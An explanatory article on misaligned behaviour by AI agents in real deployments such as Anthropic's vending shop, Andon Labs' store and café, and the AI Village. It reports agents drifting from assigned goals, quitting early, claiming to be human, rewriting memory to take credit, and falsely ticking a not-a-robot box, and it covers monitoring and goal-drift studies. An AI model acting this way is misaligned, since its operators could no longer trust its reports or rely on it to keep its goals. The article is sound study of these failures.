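# Misaligned behavior in long-running AI agents deployed in the real world

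## The deployments and how their agents work

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent can send an email, read the reply the next morning and place an order based on it. Since 2025, a few companies and research groups have run agents for weeks or months with real people, money and accounts, outside any scripted test. These trials are field deployments, and an agent's operator is whoever sets it up and gives it its goal.

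The agents have run vending machines, a shop and a café, raised money for charity and written to strangers. Many of their failures look like plain incompetence, such as bad prices and unneeded stock. Some bear on alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues what its operators want and stays within the limits they set. Agents abandoned their goals, claimed to be human, made false statements that made their work look better and used resources nobody had granted them. Behavior is misalignment-relevant if it bears on what an agent pursues or whom it obeys, and not only on how skilled it is. Telling it apart from ordinary error takes some knowledge of how the agents work and what each one had permission to do.

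### From a model to a long-running agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It keeps no record of one exchange when the next begins. It can act like a worker who remembers earlier work only because of the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025 as a shared online workplace for agents built on models from competing companies. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, describes the agents' loop in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, the scaffold assembles a prompt containing the model's identity, a description of the Village, the available tools, the current goal, recent chat messages, the agent's memory file and a limited history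 of its computer use. The model reasons about what to do next in text called a chain of thought, which may not reflect everything that drives its action. It then takes a single action, such as a click, a scroll or a message to the group chat. The outcome becomes part of what the model reads on its next turn, and the cycle repeats.

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at one time, and this limit is called the context window. After 40 actions, a Village agent therefore has to consolidate by choosing what to add to its memory file, such as a decision or the name of a file it changed. When the memory file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary, which is also in the prompt when the next session starts. Replacing a long history with a shorter summary is called compaction. After a year in the Village, an agent can draw only on notes it has condensed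 many times, and the loss of information is one possible cause of later misbehavior.

Other scaffolds address the same problem differently. The first vending-machine agent had a note-taking tool for balances and cash-flow projections, since the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs, and prompts the agent to save whatever matters just before compaction. Neither method guarantees that the agent keeps the right facts. Hanna Petersson, who works on the Stockholm café, said that once an old order drops out of the context window, the agent "completely forgets" having placed it (Associated Press, quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

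An agent also needs a trigger, because without one the model does nothing between messages. In the Village, the trigger is the start of the daily running hours. OpenClaw uses scheduled tasks and a "heartbeat", a prompt to work through a checklist that is sent every 30 minutes by default.

### Project Vend

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It ran for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop, a joint project with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, described it as the owner of a vending machine, gave it the task of generating profits, and warned that it would go bankrupt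 if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the stock, set prices on the checkout system, searched the web for products and dealt with customers over Slack, the workplace chat service. It could not do physical work, so Andon Labs staff restocked for an hourly fee. They also answered questions for free. The supply side was partly staged. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without Claudius's knowledge, and its email tool could not send real email, so errors in its correspondence had limited effect. The customers were real but hardly typical, since nearly all of them worked for Anthropic and they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they had the chance. Anyone in the building could question its conduct, and Andon Labs handled every physical delivery.

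The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Claudius now had customer-management software, a web browser, a tool for setting itself reminders and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could create payment links and collect money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a human had to take part in every purchase.

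Two other agents joined Claudius. Seymour Cash, its "CEO", had a tool for setting sales targets and a Slack channel where the two discussed strategy. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. For a while, Anthropic also handed Claudius over to reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, an adversarial setting that Anthropic did not control. Human overseers could and did overrule the agents, but Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation. Because Anthropic kept changing the architecture, the two phases have no clear boundary, and comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of a better model.

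By December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, though Anthropic reported that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs and so has a stake in its product, later told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months the machine did so well that it became a bit boring, and that he doubts humans could do much better.

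### Andon Labs' machines, store and café

Andon Labs repeated the design elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of companies in or close to the AI industry. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) lists six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, but a person had to complete the final purchase.

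Most of what is known about these agents comes from monitoring. Staff read the Slack messages. Separate oversight models scanned short, overlapping stretches of each agent's activity for clear misconduct, and a reasoning model periodically reviewed the exported history in larger chunks. Each day, a scheduled message prompted the agent to reflect on its goals and actions. Andon Labs also gave the agents a place for private notes and told them that nobody else could see the notes, but staff and the oversight models read them. According to the company, the monitoring's main weakness was limited context, because a monitor with only a short window of activity often cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth.

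In April 2026 the company moved from vending machines to a storefront. An agent called Luna manages the shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras. Luna has run on Anthropic's Claude models; in August 2026 the model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to an Andon Labs post reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and plan to run the trial for the full term, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites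 the *New York Times*.

Accounts differ on how much of this is autonomous. Petersson describes businesses with no human decision-makers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own words on the store's website, says that most daily decisions happen without human input, but that broken tools and strategic doubts go to "the Board". The employees have more protection than either description suggests, because Andon Labs formally employs them with guaranteed pay and its researchers evaluate the messages Luna sends them. The lab also helps with permits and other complicated matters, and it reviews decisions such as dismissals before carrying them out. According to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, it could have blocked one that was illegal or unethical. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the lab has had to step in several times over labour rules.

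In September 2026 the store was still open and still losing money, though the published figures conflict. Entrepreneur reported that Luna had lost $62,000 after four months. A month later, etailment reported that a little over $60,000 remained, on revenue of about $20,000. One of the two publications may have mistaken the money left for money lost. Neither figure is likely to capture the full cost. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and etailment puts the fees to Anthropic for running the model at about $20,000. On etailment's numbers, that would leave almost nothing for stock and the wages of three employees, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some bills from other funds. The company has announced that it is opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

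The Stockholm café is a smaller, related deployment. Its agent, Mona, went live on April 18, 2026, initially running on Google's Gemini, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mona had about $21,000 and short instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. It found suppliers, set the menu prices, hired baristas, kept the accounts and applied for permits. It gives the baristas their orders over Slack, and they make the coffee. Andon Labs calls the café a "controlled experiment", according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, but a single café controls for very little, and the lab later moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*.

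The café was still open in November 2026 but had not made a profit. Most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

### The AI Village

The Village's operators give its agents a series of goals rather than a single business to run. In 2025 they set a new goal every one to four weeks, and the goals ranged from raising money for charity to building an audience for a newsletter. In its review of that year, the AI Village team counted 16 goals and 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each agent gets its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google Workspace account and access to a shared group chat. In principle it can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including sending email and posting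 on social media.

The deployment began in April 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. By the last quarter of the year, ten agents were running for four to five hours a day, and in 2026 Kozobarich found 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The agents can now choose their own goals every few weeks.

Human involvement decreased over time. In the first months, anyone watching could talk to the agents in the chat, and their help contributed a lot to some of the early successes. The team closed the chat to outsiders partway through a contest to run merchandise stores. From July 2025, it generally intervened only to assign goals and when agents seemed to give up or had technical problems they could not solve. It made exceptions when staff discovered conduct that called for new rules. Under one of these rules, agents are asked not to send unsolicited messages to people. The operators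 can also retire an agent that derails the others, and the scaffold now automatically prompts idle agents. The Village is unusually open to inspection, though mostly after the fact, because anyone can read the chat logs and the agents' memories and chains of thought on the project's website.

Two features of this set-up limit how far its findings generalize. Each model has one instance with one continuing memory, so an odd habit may come from the model or only from that instance's history. The agents also read one another's messages all day. The team describes the Village's events as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often.

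### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six agents that a team led from Northeastern University deployed in order to try to break them. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some in good faith and some as attackers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four using the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer. The agents could send and receive email, talk on the chat service Discord and execute any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite the files that held their own operating instructions.

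In this study, an agent's owner configures it and can change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else who writes to the agent is a non-owner and has no administrative authority over it. Much of the testing consisted of non-owners making requests of the agents. OpenClaw's security guidance advises against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, but the researchers deliberately went against this advice.

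Despite these powers, the agents took most of their actions in response to human prompts. They rarely used heartbeats or timed tasks to pursue a goal on their own, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. Agents of Chaos is therefore better evidence about whom an agent obeys than about what it does when left alone. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, because a single concrete case was enough to show that a weakness exists.

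### Telling misalignment-relevant behavior from plain error

An agent's false statement or unwanted act may come from a missing fact, a clumsy tool or a bad guess, and the same words on a screen may also come from something closer to a motive. Andon Labs found deception hard to distinguish from hallucination and forgetfulness in its own machines. Asking the agent does not settle the matter, since its account of itself may be one more invention. Four questions about the record do better:

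- Did the error serve the agent's goal or its image? Random mistakes should hurt the agent about as often as they help it. A run of mistakes that all make its work look better needs another explanation.
- Did its context hold the truth? If the correct fact stood in the text that the model was reading when it acted, forgetting is a poor excuse. If the fact had dropped out, the likelier verdict is confabulation, a false statement produced to fill a gap, without evidence of intent to deceive.
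- Did it cross an instruction or an obvious limit? An instruction is easy to check against the prompt. An obvious limit, such as not spending other people's money without asking, takes judgement, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.
- Did it persist after correction? Most of the false statements that Andon Labs saw ended with an apology and a correct answer once somebody objected. Repeating the claim while the objection is still in view is more serious. Repeating it a week later, after compaction, may only mean that the correction got lost.

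None of these questions is about what the agent intended. The Village team found false, self-serving claims with no trace of a plan to deceive in the chain of thought, so a test that depended on stated intent would miss them. The answers also don't add up to a score. An agent can break a rule simply because it is confused. But it would be hard to explain by incompetence alone if an agent under orders to report accurately said it had met its weekly target when the ledger in its prompt showed otherwise, then repeated the claim after its operator pointed to the ledger.

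In a real case from the first phase of Project Vend, by contrast, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments through Venmo, a payment app, to an account that it had invented. This did not help Claudius reach its goal, because a shop earns nothing from payments sent to an account it does not have, and it looks foolish when customers notice. The project had a working way to take Venmo payments, so the correct details existed, but Anthropic does not report whether they were in the context window when Claudius wrote those messages. The published part of the system prompt contains no rule about payment accounts. Giving customers unchecked payment details was careless, but nothing indicates that Claudius had the right account in view and chose another. The behavior later stopped, but it is unclear whether a complaint stopped it.

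Confabulation is the best explanation, mainly because Claudius had nothing to gain from the invented payment account. If Claudius had actually opened the account for itself, sending customers the same message would have been among the most alarming incidents in the record.

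## Drift away from the assigned goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually moves from its assigned goal to another activity without being told to. An agent assigned to raise money might set up a spreadsheet to log donations, add a sheet for contacts, tidy the formatting and, a week later, be doing little besides working on the spreadsheet. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as hard to detect while it is happening, because each step looks sensible when the agent takes it.

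Forgetting the goal can look like drift from the outside. If compaction has dropped the goal from an agent's notes, the agent has forgotten the goal rather than drifted from it. Forgetting is a weak explanation for apparent drift in the AI Village because every session's prompt contains the current goal. Stopping early differs from both drift and forgetting because the agent doesn't replace the goal with another activity.

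Drift is harder to distinguish from a reasonable change of plan. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates the two by whether the agent's governing objective has changed. An agent fixing a login bug is still pursuing its goal if it updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it goes on to optimize unrelated database queries. Real cases are usually less clear, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators still lack a criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation.

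Nobody knows how common drift is. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents and counted 56 as accumulated behavioral drift, 13 of which involved agents with high autonomy. Their category is broader than goal drift, since it includes a chatbot that picked up abusive language from its users. The count probably also misses many cases, because an agent that spends a week formatting cells seldom makes the news. Their example of goal drift itself is a shop agent whose customers persuaded it to cut its prices to zero. Since the customers supplied the new direction, the case bears more on whom an agent obeys.

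### Weeks of spreadsheets

The clearest field cases are two OpenAI models in the AI Village, o3 and GPT-5. According to the AI Village team, both neglected their assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes o3 ignoring all prompts to work on the goals while it got 856 rows into a "MASTER SPREADSHEET".

o3's habit of building spreadsheets seems to have started as useful work. o3 joined in April 2025, while the Village was raising money for charity. It set up the donation tracker and online forms while other agents debated strategy, according to AI Digest's *o3*, a Claude-written summary that may contain errors. The tracker was useful for the fundraiser, but o3 kept building spreadsheets under later goals that had little use for them.

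The team does not say in its review of 2025 what brought either agent back to its goals. The operators removed o3 at the end of November for repeatedly spreading invented information, not for drifting. This is the hardest of the Village's cases of drift to explain as a mistake, because the agents had the goal in their prompts and continued to drift anyway.

### Plans and checks that outgrew their purpose

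Kozobarich describes a scavenger hunt that the Village's agents expanded until it became unworkable, all within five minutes. The agents had received a tool for asking people to do tasks in the physical world and had been encouraged to brainstorm uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed a collective artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then added time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and a schedule that followed the sun across 24 time zones. They called one another's ideas "brilliant", and o3 began a flowchart and planned an analytics dashboard. Kozobarich mentions no intervention that rescued a workable version.

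The agents were assigned to brainstorm, so a grandiose idea alone was not drift. They drifted when they designed data formats and fallback procedures before anyone had established that even one person would take part. Kozobarich also describes a similar case outside the Village, in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall. Hall's agents were supposed to write a constitution and then use it to make policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating process than making policy, even though they had warned against this in one of their own texts.

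The 2026 fundraiser is a more mixed case. On April 2 the operators asked a group of agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders. They reasoned that people might not trust a campaign run by AI, and according to Kozobarich they put more effort into building and promoting ways to verify the campaign than into reaching donors. Five days in, when the campaign had raised $115 from three supporters, an update by Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) pointed readers to a "machine-readable state packet". Two days later, AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* told programmers how to confirm the total through two software interfaces, one of which showed $0.

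The agents had some excuse because, as *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) points out, the operators' rule against unsolicited messages still applied. Checks were also much easier for the agents to produce than contacts. But the rule still allowed them to publish material for people, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, according to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026).

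People partly redirected the agents to fundraising. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), whose narrative was also written by a Claude model, the agents believed they had already beaten the previous year's total, which they took to be $232. Twelve days into the campaign, a staff member told them the real figure was $1,984. Another staff member urged them to do more than post links, and a viewer told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The agents responded by making videos and games, although Claude Opus 4.7, which joined near the end, still wrote a series of 33 posts centred on verification.

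The agents raised $510 from 17 donors. That total is a poor measure of drift because Tekofsky attributes the shortfall mainly to a smaller human audience, which was partly due to closing the chat to outsiders.

### Quitting early and talking all night

During a run of short, technically broken sessions in the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early. It had not replaced its goal with another project, so this was early stopping rather than drift. Kozobarich interprets the behavior as avoidance of failure, which is plausible given the faulty sessions. The agent returned to work only after repeated nudges. When one agent in the Village announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others tended to follow.

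The AI agents running Anthropic's shop were assigned to make a profit, but staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its "CEO", Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", saying that sales had gone from nothing to $527 "+infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with an ultimate final confirmation. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped these conversations. Anthropic does not report how much money they cost the shop, but Cash also approved most requests for leniency towards customers, which may well have cost more than the conversations did.

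### Goal drift under controlled conditions

None of these cases has a comparison run in which the agent did the same task without the suspected cause. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built such comparisons in a stock-trading simulation. The agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, and its system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Some stocks served that goal and others served a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

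In one test, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while it received emails and news articles promoting the competing goal. None contained a direct instruction to switch. In another, the system prompt contained instructions to pursue the competing goal temporarily, as a step towards the assigned goal, and then return to the assigned goal. The main drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed baseline run, minus the share in the test run. Shares of 80% and 60%, for example, would give a score of 0.2. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum. A second score measured failure to sell stocks left over from the temporary goal.

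All four models, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o generation, drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for an emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. Agents found it harder to return to the assigned goal after a temporary one, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters on the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions showed no drift in 240 runs. Across models, agents drifted more by failing to sell the old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

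Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original instruction alone caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token (a small unit of text), and drift mostly fell. Next they kept the user messages but filled the agent's side of the history with random strings, and drift rose as these accumulated. The agents apparently tended to continue whatever pattern filled their context. Most of the correlations behind this second result were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

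In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation on newer models with a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with the old transcript in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

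When models inherited a transcript with a long stretch spent on a temporary goal, most then put new money into stocks that fit the assigned goal but kept the stocks they already held that didn't fit it. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent ordered a queue of patients, most models did well at returning to the assigned goal, so the size of the effect depends on the task. The results still matter for the Village because agents there start each session from months of their own notes and a chat full of other agents' work.

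The wording of the assignment also affects drift. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent under pressure to widen a mailing contacted people outside its authorized group in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions specified the purpose, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague. Even with a specified purpose, it drew up a list that included ineligible people in every run, so an evaluator who checked only the sent emails would have missed the drift in most of those runs.

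### A rival goal or no signal for "done"

Drift may occur because the agent has its own goal that competes with the assigned one. If so, the agent should pursue that same goal across different assignments, even after reminders and even when a task has a clear end. Kozobarich gives a simpler explanation: agents lack a stable signal for when they have achieved an open-ended goal, so they construct poor substitutes. In that case, agents should drift toward whatever substitute is most readily available, and they should sometimes stop too soon and sometimes carry on too long.

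Most of the field cases fit the simpler account. "Raise as much money as you can" has no end point, but an agent can finish verifying a total. Sonnet 4.5's early exits are hard to explain by a drive towards some other project, and nudges were enough to end them. The overnight messages at the shop consist largely of declarations that everything is finished, each of which prompted another reply. The lack of a stopping point does not explain their spiritual vocabulary. Anthropic compares them to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its documentation for Claude 4, a tendency of conversations between Claude models to drift into such themes. The model's own tendencies probably explain the spiritual themes, while the exchange probably ran so long because it had no stopping point.

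The spreadsheets fit less well, since they recurred under several goals, continued for weeks against instructions and appeared in two models from one company. The AI Village team concluded that its agents had developed "distinct proclivities that overrode explicit instructions over time". But these proclivities may be only habits. o3 started out as the agent that built trackers, so its memory was presumably filled with notes about them, and the simulations suggest that agents continue what their context contains. Similarly, the fundraiser's agents promoted the campaign to other AI agents just after spending a week interacting with agents outside the Village. Because the Village had only one o3, nobody can separate the model's preferences from that instance's habits.

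The best evidence for competing goals comes from coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the rule favoring speed more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It barely drifted under the rule favoring security. If the agent were simply continuing a pattern or losing track of its instructions, it should not matter so much which value the rule favored.

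This shows that values learned in training can override an operator's instruction, but only in a narrow setting. All three pairs of values involved security or privacy. Some of the comments were also made to look like mandatory notices from legal or security staff, so an agent that followed one may have mistaken it for a newer instruction. o3 was under no comparable pressure to work on spreadsheets. A missing stop signal and accumulated habit explain most of the recorded behavior in the Village and the shop without assuming a rival goal, but the cause of o3's behavior is still unresolved.

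Developers have begun to add outside checks on whether an agent has met its goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes common agent systems that run such a check before the agent can declare completion. The check may find drift only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. It is also of little use for a goal such as raising as much money as possible, which no result fully meets.

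### Whether newer models stay on task

The AI Village team found that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer than those from the spring, though they often became less effective after doing the most obvious work. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of leaving goals for spreadsheets, but it had also had less time to do so, since OpenAI released it only in December 2025 and o3 had been in the Village for more than seven months. Still, the improvement is consistent with what Menon and colleagues measured under pressure in the simulation.

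The 2026 fundraiser suggests that drift has become less blatant. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.4 no longer idled and looped like earlier GPT models, but it did a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor what was going on. Claude Opus agents posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for AI agents. Kimi K2.6, which joined in the last days, also flooded agent message boards and then waited. An operator who checked only whether these agents were active and talking about the campaign could easily have missed the problem, whereas o3's 856 rows were clearly not fundraising.

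## Agents that lose track of who or what they are

An agent can stick to its goal and still get basic facts about itself wrong. It may claim to have a human body, for instance by promising to carry a parcel upstairs. It may invent a personal history, such as a meeting that never happened. When it works with other agents, it may mistake their actions for its own. It may also misjudge whether its situation is real, for example by treating real customers as part of a test. An agent can make more than one of these errors, as when the agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office claimed both a human body and a made-up past within a day.

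### Claudius on March 31 and April 1, 2025

Anthropic reports that on the afternoon of March 31, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius's replies became irritable, and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

The argument continued overnight. Claudius claimed that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. From about this point it wrote as though it were human.

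Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* gives more detail about what appears to be the same dispute, but no dates. Customers had complained about unfulfilled orders, and Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management to report an employee's "unprofessional language and tone". It said it had also phoned the lab's main office. Axel Backlund, one of the lab's founders, replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that there was no main office. Claudius, which has no body, answered that it distinctly recalled appearing at the headquarters in person, and gave the Simpsons' address.

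On the morning of April 1, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

When Claudius registered that it was April Fool's Day, it used the date to explain away its claim to be human. Its internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. The meeting never happened, and nobody had played such a joke. Claudius gave the baffled staff the same explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

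Confabulation describes Claudius's behavior better than forgetting or deceit, although it persisted through repeated correction. The system prompt had contained the line "You are a digital agent" from the beginning, along with a note that the humans at Andon Labs could do physical work on Claudius's behalf. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation, unless the scaffold somehow failed to show the prompt. Deceit doesn't fit well either. Promising deliveries that could never arrive would only have annoyed customers. The story about the meeting did shift the blame to somebody else, but Claudius also wrote it into its own notes, where a lie meant for the staff would have served little purpose.

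### Other invented bodies and biographies

According to the AI Village team, agents in early 2025 occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned events and experiments to attend in person. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes one such plan, from a task in which the agents had to design and run an experiment on human subjects. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 added experiment rooms, human experimenters and time slots, none of which existed. The operators stepped in because the design promised participants money and confidentiality that the agents could not provide. Tekofsky suggests that the agents may have been copying the human researchers in their training data, who have bodies, but she notes that this explains only part of the failure.

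Booking a room is weaker evidence of confusion than describing one's tie, because Sonnet 3.7 may have been filling in the usual parts of a psychology study without assuming anything about who would be in the room. Still, Claudius ran on the same model, with a different scaffold and job.

o3's errors were more personal. In AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, four agents are looking for a venue in the San Francisco area, and Opus 4 proposes telephoning a library. Opus 4 then realized that it could not make a call, and Sonnet 3.7 asked the staff to do it. o3 insisted that it had the call covered, although it had no phone and no voice. It also referred to its "personal alumni slack", a chat group for former classmates or colleagues, and it briefly went by the name Olivia Zhao. All three agents worked in the same Village and read the same chat, so the set-up alone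 cannot account for o3's mistake. Sonnet 3.7 got this one right, which suggests that a model's grasp of what it is can vary from one task to the next.

An agent can sound human without being confused about what it is. Sonnet 3.7 named itself Claude Sinclair, but taking a name is not a claim to be human. When o3 was signing up for an account, it left a box declaring that it was not a robot blank, waited an hour for a confirmation email, and then ticked the box. The declaration was false, but the website offered no other way to get an account. The Claude models tended to hesitate at such boxes.

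An agent can also invent human colleagues without being confused about whether they exist. On one of Andon Labs' vending machines, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b named four people on a pricing team that did not exist. In its reasoning, it had first noted that it had no names to give. Anthropic has published no comparable reasoning for Claudius's invention of "Sarah", so outsiders cannot check whether Claudius went through a similar step.

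### Claiming another agent's work

In November 2025 the Village's agents, five of them Claude models, were writing blogs. A reader asked in a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog whether its training to follow instructions made it too gullible for long tasks. Opus 4.5 mentioned the comment in the group chat on the morning of November 27. Twelve minutes later Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the reader had asked the question on Sonnet 4.5's own blog, "as I mentioned earlier", though it had not mentioned this before. It then searched its four posts, did not find the comment, and reported that the comment did not seem to exist, even though it quoted Opus 4.5's message about having answered it.

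Opus 4.5 then doubted its record, which was correct. It misread the comment page, concluded it had imagined its reply, and replied again. It later found both replies, but still published a post describing the first as a hallucination. Another reader corrected it. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 had written its own post responding to the comment, as if the comment had been addressed to it. On the day Opus 4.5 joined the Village, Claude Haiku 4.5 had also published an introduction claiming to be new there.

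These errors follow from how the agents identify their own replies. An agent has to find a reply in its context or memory file and match the name beside it to its own. When names differ by only one word or a version number, it can easily match the wrong one.

In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how Gemini 3 Pro took credit for a correction from Adam, the Village's director. Adam had told the agents that the software bugs they kept reporting were mostly their own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. The agent then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own rigorous testing, and it left Adam out. This version made Gemini 3 Pro look better, and later sessions would start from it. Kozobarich and Horwitz call their observations far from rigorous, but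 anyone can compare the rewritten memory file with the chat log.

### Gemini 3 Pro's simulated year

Gemini 3 Pro joined the Village on November 19, 2025 and left the following March, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*. On New Year's Eve, it correctly gave the date and the day of the project in its chain of thought, then added "in this simulation". Kozobarich and Horwitz also report that it believed it was living in a "simulated 2025" and suspected it was in a test. They think one likely contributor is that Gemini 3 models tend not to accept that time has passed since their training data ended. An agent with this tendency can read the correct date and still treat it as fictional.

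During a chess tournament, the same agent seemed to think that a human was operating its computer, and that this person was getting slow and needed coffee. The idea may have come from the Village, where agents can ask for a human volunteer to take over a task. The agent might have mistaken a slow interface for a tired volunteer, though no published evidence confirms this.

Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model rewrites the Geminis' reasoning before it appears on the Village's website, because some passages open with remarks like "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today". If they are right, "in this simulation" could be the smaller model's phrase. But Gemini 3 Pro also posted its internal processing directly to the chat, and Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it gets confused about its identity outside the Village too.

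The AI Village team has observed that agents from early 2025 sometimes mistook themselves for people, while those from late 2025 more often assume that they are in training or under evaluation. The newer assumption is reasonable, since Project Vend was an experiment in which Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler. But agents are wrong to conclude that nothing outside the test is real, because the Village's agents can email people who never agreed to take part.

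### What might have set Claudius off

Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, said "we just genuinely don't know" when CBS News asked him about the blazer and tie in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

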